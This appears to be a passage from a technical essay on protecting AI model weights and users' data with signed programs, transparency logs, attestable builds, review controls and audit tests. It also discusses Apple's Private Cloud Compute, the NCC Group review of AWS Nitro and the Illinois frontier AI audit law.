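Logging a program doesn't show that it is safe. The log's operator adds any entry that has the right format and signature, so an attacker with the signing key can log a malicious program and get a valid inclusion proof. But he can't delete the entry, and a monitor that compares each new entry with the list of approved builds would find it. If nobody runs such a monitor, the log is of little use until an investigation starts.

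A monitor that checks the log every hour should be in time to stop a theft of weights that traffic limits have slowed, but not a leak of users' conversations. A developer could therefore have the loader run a program only after its entry has been in the log for a day, so that monitors have time to object. This would also delay urgent fixes by a day, and the loader would need a clock that the untrusted server can't change.

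A company that wants to keep its programs secret can log just their hashes. Outsiders then learn how often it releases programs but nothing about what they do, and the company can still detect a release it didn't make.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built its system for AI requests around a public log of server software. A phone sends data only to servers whose software is in the log, so an attacker who changes a server's software has to publish the change before phones will send data to that server. Apple made the commitments below before the system launched in 2024.

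Apple said it would log the measurements of all code that runs on the servers. It would also publish every production image, including the operating system and applications, within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant software updates became available, whichever came first. Researchers can examine an image and check it against the log. Apple promised them tools for running a slightly modified version of the image on a Mac, rewards for important findings, and the source code of some of the most security-critical components.

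This is much more than most cloud services offer, but it has gaps. A malicious release could serve requests for weeks before anyone outside Apple saw the image, because the log entry contains only a hash. Researchers also receive mostly compiled software, where a well-hidden flaw is harder to find than in source code. And Apple writes the phone software that performs the check, so an attacker who controlled Apple's phone releases could remove the check.

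A log of software also can't reveal a physical attack on a server, because the server's measurements may still be correct. Apple tries to make such an attack useless against a chosen victim. The request leaves out the user's identity, another company's relay hides the phone's network address, and the phone encrypts the request for only a small group of servers. An attacker who has compromised one server can't steer a particular person's requests to it, so they would have to compromise many servers and risk discovery.

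Anthropic's loader would need a different kind of log from Apple's. On Apple's servers, the hardware attestation covers all the code that can run, and nothing can compile new code later. The measurement of a trusted loader covers only the loader, not the programs it accepts afterwards. If a customer's computer checked that measurement against a log, it could confirm that the right loader was running, but not which program was reading the customer's text. The programs therefore need their own log entries, which the loader has to check.

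Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing, which WhatsApp uses, have the same basic aim as Apple's system. Useful points of comparison are who runs and who witnesses each log, whether the user's device refuses a server that isn't in the log, and whether researchers receive the complete software or only hashes. An outside audit can supplement these measures, but it covers only the version the auditors examined, and the company may release another the following week.

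*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such a system by mid-2027.

### Outside validators with their own key servers

So far the developer has run every builder and key server itself. Anthropic was exploring an alternative in which other parties do some of this work but gave no details, so the following is one way such a system could operate.

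Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to an AI service. It asks a security company to examine the loader's source, build the loader and work out its measurement. The hospital then encrypts the records with a key held by the security company's key server, which releases the key only to a loader with the approved measurement. If the AI developer or an attacker changes the loader, the new loader can't read the records until the security company has examined and approved it.

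Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone other than the model's owner who controls the key server for the model's weights can decrypt them if they also get the encrypted copy. The developer can avoid this by splitting the key between two servers. It generates a random number as long as the key and combines it with the key bit by bit (XOR) to get a second number. Each server holds one of the two numbers. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key, but a loader that passes both servers' checks can combine them to recover it.

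If the decryption key is split between servers run by two organisations, an attacker who takes over the developer's cloud account and edits its key policy gets only one share, which is useless without the other. The split doesn't restrict the developer itself, which had the weights before it encrypted them and may have kept a copy of the whole key. An outage at either server also stops new machines from starting, and each new loader has to wait for both organisations to approve it.

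The validator has to check the programs as well as the loader. If the developer's pipeline alone signs the programs, an attacker in the pipeline can still place a malicious one alongside the hospital's records. The validator would need its own signing key, and the loader would have to require both signatures. The validator would then be an independent builder that has to read and build every change on the day the developer wants to release it, which would probably be expensive. A developer could limit the expense by requiring the second signature only for the few programs that are allowed to release data.

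NVIDIA describes a lighter arrangement in which the parties agree on signed software, measured builds, allowed network connections, logging rules and a policy for releasing keys, without unrestricted access to each other's source code. It says high-assurance deployments may still need source review, an outside audit or evidence from reproducible builds. Without any of these, the hospital would know that the software hadn't changed since the agreement but would have to rely on the developer's account of what it does.

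### Proving something about secret source code

An AI developer may not want to publish its accelerator code, because it could reveal the model's architecture. The developer could show the source to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but everyone else would still need a way to connect the audited source to the running program. An attestable build supplies that connection without revealing the source, because its hardware attestation contains only hashes. The auditor signs a statement that she has read the source with a certain hash, and the hardware attestation links that hash to the program's hash. The customer's key server or the loader then checks that the auditor's statement and the attestation contain the same source hash. Hugenroth and his colleagues suggest putting such audit statements in the transparency log.

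The developer also has to protect the source during the build. With Kettle, it can check the builder's hardware attestation before sending the source over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine. Arko and Asad say the company hosting the machine never sees readable source, though they exclude invasive physical attacks from that claim.

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) replaces the human auditor with automated tools. Tools such as a vulnerability scanner or an AI code reviewer examine the source code inside a protected environment. The hardware attestation then covers the source's hash, the tools' settings and their verdicts. A customer checks that the source hash and build settings match between the audit and the build, and that the running program came from that build. She learns the verdicts without seeing any code. The prototype ran Bandit, a scanner for Python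 code, on an Intel processor.

Imamura notes that a developer could run many audits and show only the favourable ones. Customers should therefore specify in advance the tools and settings they require. Audits are also limited by what their tools can detect. Testing a program with random inputs for ten hours shows only that nothing failed in that time. A dishonest engineer can run the same tools privately and adjust her code until they find nothing. Automated audits of secret code are a useful addition to human review, but they should not replace it.

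### Faithful copies of malicious source

Suppose two engineers conspire, or an honest reviewer misses a well-hidden flaw, and the repository accepts source that leaks weights when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Three independent builders compile it and get the same hash. An attestable builder correctly certifies that the program came from that commit. The log adds an entry, and the monitor finds a matching approved build, so it raises no alarm. The loader runs the program because the pipeline worked as designed.

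An outside validator who examines the code adds a kind of protection that another builder doesn't, because only someone who reads the source again could stop a flaw that earlier reviewers missed. The validator may miss it too.

These additions do make such an attack easier to investigate. Hugenroth and his colleagues say that attestable builds would have forced the XZ Utils attacker to put his hidden script in the repository rather than only in the release archive. Reviewers might still have overlooked it. But once someone discovers malicious source, engineers can use the build records and the log to find every program that contains it and to look up who wrote and approved the change. They can then make the loaders reject those programs.

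## Checking that the control works

Anthropic claims that its signing server "ensures that any code that's run has been reviewed by multiple engineers". An auditor can't test that sentence as it stands, because Anthropic doesn't define "multiple" or "any code". She should first ask the company to write down how many people besides the author must approve a change, which files count as programs, and which machines the rule covers. Then she can check what has to be true for the claim to hold:

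- The loader runs nothing without a valid signature, including scripts and settings that affect where data goes.
- Nobody can get a signature except from the signing service, which signs only builds of reviewed source.
- The build service adds nothing to the source that engineers reviewed.
- Nobody, including an administrator, can change the production branch without the required approvals, and those approvals cover the final version.
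- The approvals come from different people, who have read the code.
- Only machines running the approved loader can get the decryption keys, and no single person can change which loader that is.
- Engineers have also read the outside libraries, or the company says openly that its claim excludes them.

Few companies could meet the last condition without the exclusion. A company that admits it needs the exclusion makes a weaker claim, but one that an auditor can check.

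### Ten tests

| Test | Expected result | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Send the loader an unsigned program | The loader refuses it | The signature check is off, or there is a way around it |
| 2. Change one byte of a signed program and send it with its original manifest | The loader refuses it | The loader believes the hash in the manifest without computing its own |
| 3. Send a withdrawn version with its genuine signature, before and after a restart | The loader refuses it both times | The minimum version doesn't reach the loaders, or they lose it when they restart |
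| 4. Try to merge a change with one approval too few, from an engineer's account and then an administrator's | The repository blocks both attempts | The review rule is off or exempts administrators |
| 5. Ask the signing service to sign a program built from an unprotected branch | The service refuses and records the request | An attacker with one engineer's account could get unreviewed code signed |
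| 6. Try to edit the key server's policy alone | The edit has no effect until a second person approves it | One administrator, or a thief with that account, could decrypt the weights |
| 7. Request keys from an altered loader, from a loader in debug mode, and with a hardware attestation whose signature is invalid | The key server refuses all three | The policy is too loose, or the key server checks hardware attestations incorrectly |
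| 8. Compare every signature, and every program the loaders have run, with the list of successful builds | Everything matches | Somebody signed a program outside the pipeline, or the records are incomplete |
| 9. Trace a random sample of running programs back to their reviews | Every program has the required approvals | People have been getting around the review rule |
| 10. Count emergency overrides and every period when a rule was off | None for the loader or key server, and a written reason and later review for any elsewhere | Staff can bypass the control, and perhaps do so routinely |

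A refusal is evidence that a check works only if that check caused the refusal. If the auditor sends an unsigned program built for the wrong chip, the loader may reject it because of the chip, and she would learn nothing about the signature check. She should start with a program that the loader accepts, change one thing, and read the recorded reason for the refusal.

She can run the loader tests on a spare machine with a dummy model. The spare machine must start the same loader as the production machines, which she can confirm by comparing their measurements. She needs to test the repository's rules and the key server's policy in production, because a copy may have different settings. A harmless edit is enough, such as a new comment in the source code or a changed description in the policy.

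A few senior people have to authorise the tests, but the staff who watch for alarms shouldn't know when the tests will happen, so that the auditor also learns whether anyone notices. If the key server blocks a lone administrator's edit and nobody asks him about it the next day, an attacker could keep trying other methods.

A company that reports zero emergency overrides may have had none, or it may not record them. The auditor can carry out an override on a test system and see whether it appears in the records. She should also look for changes that had the same effect as an override but weren't labeled as one, such as adding an approver in the morning and removing them in the afternoon.

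A system can pass all ten tests and still be vulnerable to attacks that nobody thought to try. For example, a loader that refuses one unsigned program may accept another that exploits a bug in how the loader reads the manifest. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend security reviews and red-team exercises, in which hired experts attack the system as a real intruder would. They also note that when engineers update a protected program, the list of outside services it may contact can become outdated. A red team could look for services that the program no longer needs but can still reach.

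A customer can't run most of these tests because she has no access to the repository or the signing service. She may be able to check the loader's hardware attestation if the developer lets her. In the whitepaper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this check as optional, along with an audit of how her data moves through the system. Without these checks, they say, her data may still be confidential, but she has to trust the model's owner as well as the cloud provider.

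### Tracing a sample of programs

For the ninth test, the auditor should choose programs from the loaders' records of what they ran. A sample from the repository's list of approved changes would contain only approved changes and would miss any program that never went through the repository. She should also sample from the distinct programs rather than from the machines, because a sample of machines would rarely include the one server in 1,000 that ran a malicious program.

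For each program, she then works backwards:

1. Take the hash that the loader recorded and find the signed manifest for it.
2. Find the provenance record for the same hash and read which commit the build service fetched.
3. Find every change that entered the source since the last revision she has checked, and the approvals for each one.
4. Check that the approvals cover the final version and come from the required number of different people, none of whom is the author.
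5. Confirm with the company's staff records that each account belonged to a person who was authorised to approve that code at the time.

Suppose the loaders ran 2,000 different programs in a year. The auditor picks 60 at random, and all 60 trace back to proper review. If a share *p* of all programs had lacked review, the chance of 60 clean results would have been (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 60 times. She looks for the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

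```
(1 − p)^60 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049
```

She can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 5% of programs lacked review. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the sample size, here 3/60, or 5%.

That may be less reassuring than it sounds, because 5% of 2,000 programs is 100 programs, and an attacker needs only one. A clean sample of 300 would lower the limit to about 1%, or 20 programs.

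If exactly one of the 2,000 programs bypassed review, a sample of 60 has a 3% chance of including it (60/2,000). For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to trace 1,900 programs. Sampling is a good way to find careless habits, such as a team often approving its own changes, but it is likely to miss a single deliberate bypass. The eighth test is better for finding one because a computer can compare the records of all 2,000 programs. That test should also check that each build has the required approvals, which leaves the auditor more time for questions that need a person.

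The auditor should trace every version of the few programs that can turn the model's results into a reply, because those programs could also leak the weights. Sampling is enough for the other programs.

If one of the 60 programs fails, the upper limit rises to about 7.7%, but the cause of the failure matters more than the new figure. An engineer may have merged a harmless fix during an outage, or somebody may have found a reliable way around the rule. The auditor should find out what happened before sampling more programs, and she should report the failure even if the next 60 pass.

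Even if every change has the required approvals, the reviewers may not have read the code. The auditor can check how long reviewers spent on each change. A reviewer who approved 900 lines in 40 seconds didn't read them. The company can also send changes with planted flaws through its normal review, with a separate block that keeps them from reaching production. If reviewers approve seven out of ten, the company is following its review rule, but the reviews stop few flaws. Ten changes are too few to estimate a precise rate, but that result would still be strong evidence of a problem.

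### How much each kind of evidence is worth

Most customers will never see such test results, so they have to judge the control by what a company publishes. The list below ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it adds | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A company's statement | The company has committed itself in public | The control may be incomplete, or the wording may be vague |
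| A design document | Outsiders can look for mistakes in the plan | The company may not have built the system that way |
| An auditor's report | Somebody independent has checked whether the control operated | The company chose the scope and paid the auditor |
| A test by outsiders | People whom the company doesn't control have tried to break the system | They can test only the parts they can reach |

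For code review, the order of the last two can reverse. Outsiders can analyze a published program, but they can't see who approved it in a private repository, so an auditor with inside access provides better evidence. It also matters whether the evidence concerns the right control, since a thorough audit of a company's door locks doesn't help a customer who wants to know about its code.

The same caution applies to the public record, in which the stronger evidence concerns other controls.

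| Disclosure | Kind of evidence | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 call for two-party control | A company's statement | Access to production systems, and secure software development |
| Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards | A company's statement | Two-party authorisation, change management and limits on outgoing data |
| OpenAI's posts on its 2026 certificate replacements | A company's statement | Signing keys for its apps |
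| Anthropic's loader post and the accompanying whitepaper | A design document | Signed programs that several engineers have reviewed |
| Google's description of Binary Authorization for Borg | A design document | Review and build checks for Google's own services |
| NCC Group's 2023 review of AWS Nitro | An outside review of a design | Whether Amazon's staff can reach customers' data |
| Apple's audit reports on Private Cloud Compute | An auditor's report | How new servers get their certificates |
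| Apple's research tools for Private Cloud Compute | A means for outsiders to run tests | The software on Apple's servers |

In 2023, Anthropic called for two-party control over every system that developers use to build, train, host and deploy frontier models, and suggested that governments make its recommended development practices a condition of buying AI services. It wrote that it "is implementing" two-party control, but a customer can't tell from this whether it had finished or which systems it had covered. It also argued that the SSDF and SLSA frameworks together give a deployed model a chain of custody back to its developer. That chain is useful, but it can be complete even if only one person has read the code.

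OpenAI's posts are also company statements, but they are more credible than most because a company has little reason to report mistakes it didn't make. But the posts are about OpenAI's apps, so they are weak evidence about how it signs the programs that handle its model weights.

Google's description is more specific than Anthropic's because it covers a system already in use. But Google exempts some machine-learning code from its review rule, so a customer can't assume that the rule applies to the programs that run Google's AI models.

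### The reviews of AWS and Apple

Amazon hired the security consultancy NCC Group in late 2022 to review the architecture of Nitro, the system beneath its virtual machines, with a focus on specific security claims that Amazon makes about Nitro (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). AWS quotes NCC Group as finding no gaps "as a matter of design" that would compromise those claims. One of the claims is that Amazon's employees have no way to log in to the machines that host customers' work.

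This matters for a trusted loader because Anthropic relies on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the review as a case where a third party verified limits on staff access, which outsiders usually find hard to check. But "verified" is a strong word for an architecture review, in which reviewers assess whether a system would be secure if built as designed. A mistake in the finished system could still let somebody in. The review is also more than three years old. AWS began offering hardware attestation for ordinary virtual machines more than two years after NCC Group published it, so a customer who relies on that feature needs newer evidence.

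Apple publishes an independent audit report on Private Cloud Compute every quarter, each covering the previous twelve months. These are SOC 3 reports, which are public audits of a company's internal controls. Apple lists four. In the latest, for the year to 30 April 2026, the accounting firm EY (2026) concludes that Apple's controls were effective throughout.

The controls concern provisioning, which prepares a new server and gives it the certificate it needs to receive users' requests. Apple issues these certificates at formal ceremonies that require staff from three teams. Before a server gets a certificate, software checks it in five ways and compares its measurements with the approved values in Apple's transparency log. Another control confirms that the offline signing devices have issued no certificates outside a ceremony. A developer with a trusted loader could use almost the same control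 to look for programs signed outside the pipeline.

The checking software can also run a single check on one server and show the full responses, so a person can repeat the check by hand. This is a good feature to ask for in any pipeline, because an auditor who sees only "passed" on a screen has to trust the program that displays it.

EY's opinion leaves out much of what a sceptical customer would want to know:

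- It gives no assurance about the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, or about Apple's wider cybersecurity programme.
- It doesn't cover physical security at the three outside companies that house some of the servers. Apple reads those companies' own audit reports once a year instead.
- Apple's listed commitments include the three-team rule for certificates, but no rule that several engineers must review each software change.
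- It is addressed to Apple, members of Apple's security research device programme and its business customers. Other people may read the report on certain terms, but they may not rely on it.

The audit is therefore strong evidence that Apple prepares its servers carefully, but almost no evidence that two people read the code those servers run. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announces the release of the research tools Apple had promised. Outsiders can use them to look for flaws in that code without relying on Apple's word for how many engineers reviewed it.

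A customer negotiating with an AI developer could ask for an auditor's report that covers the acceptance rule, code review, signing and the key server's policy. The report should list the loader's measurement, the dates, the number of programs the auditor traced and every failure. If the developer offers a general security certificate instead, the customer should read its scope first.

### What the Illinois audit law will reach

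Illinois will soon require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the AI safety law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to the Springfield Business Journal. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, calls Illinois the first state to require such audits. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that neither California nor New York requires them.

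The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. It applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

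The Act requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The auditor then checks whether the developer has substantially complied, and assesses its internal controls in detail. The Act doesn't mention signed programs, build services or review by several engineers.

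How much of the pipeline the audit covers therefore depends largely on what the developer has promised. If a company writes that two engineers besides the author approve every program that runs next to the weights, an auditor could trace a sample of programs and report any without those approvals. The auditor has much less to test if the company writes only that it follows good industry practice. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer commitments.

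A developer that makes the precise promise will face a reasonably serious audit. The auditor must have access to all the materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require her to work on its premises and forbid her from taking notes or copies. This is sensible because detailed notes on a signing pipeline would help an attacker.

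The word "unreleased" could be read in two ways. It may cover all weights that a company hasn't published, including those of a model that customers already use through an online service, or only those of models that aren't yet available to anyone. Under the narrower reading, the required description would leave out the weights in a loader that serves customers. The Illinois General Assembly defined "deploy" but not "release". Elsewhere, the Act requires developers to publish a model's "release date" when they deploy it, which supports the narrower reading. The broader reading fits the law's purpose better, since a model is just as worth stealing after its launch.

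The Act mostly doesn't cover customers' conversations. The framework deals with catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A malicious program that copied a law firm's prompts would fall far below that threshold. Even a theft of weights is reportable only if it leads to death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so the Act might not require a developer to report a stolen model.

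The public will see only part of each audit. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove details to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it generally has to describe the kind of material removed and explain why. It might well remove the number of programs that lacked proper review.

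Developers may eventually be able to follow a federal standard instead, if Illinois officials designate one as equivalent. The Act requires the substitute to include independent audits of how a developer assesses catastrophic risks and reports incidents. That condition doesn't mention the security of the weights, so a developer that switched might face an audit less relevant to its signing pipeline.

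The Act also protects employees who report violations if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. These employees may or may not include the engineers who run a build service. An engineer who sees an administrator merge a change alone could report a bypass that a sample of 60 programs would almost certainly miss.
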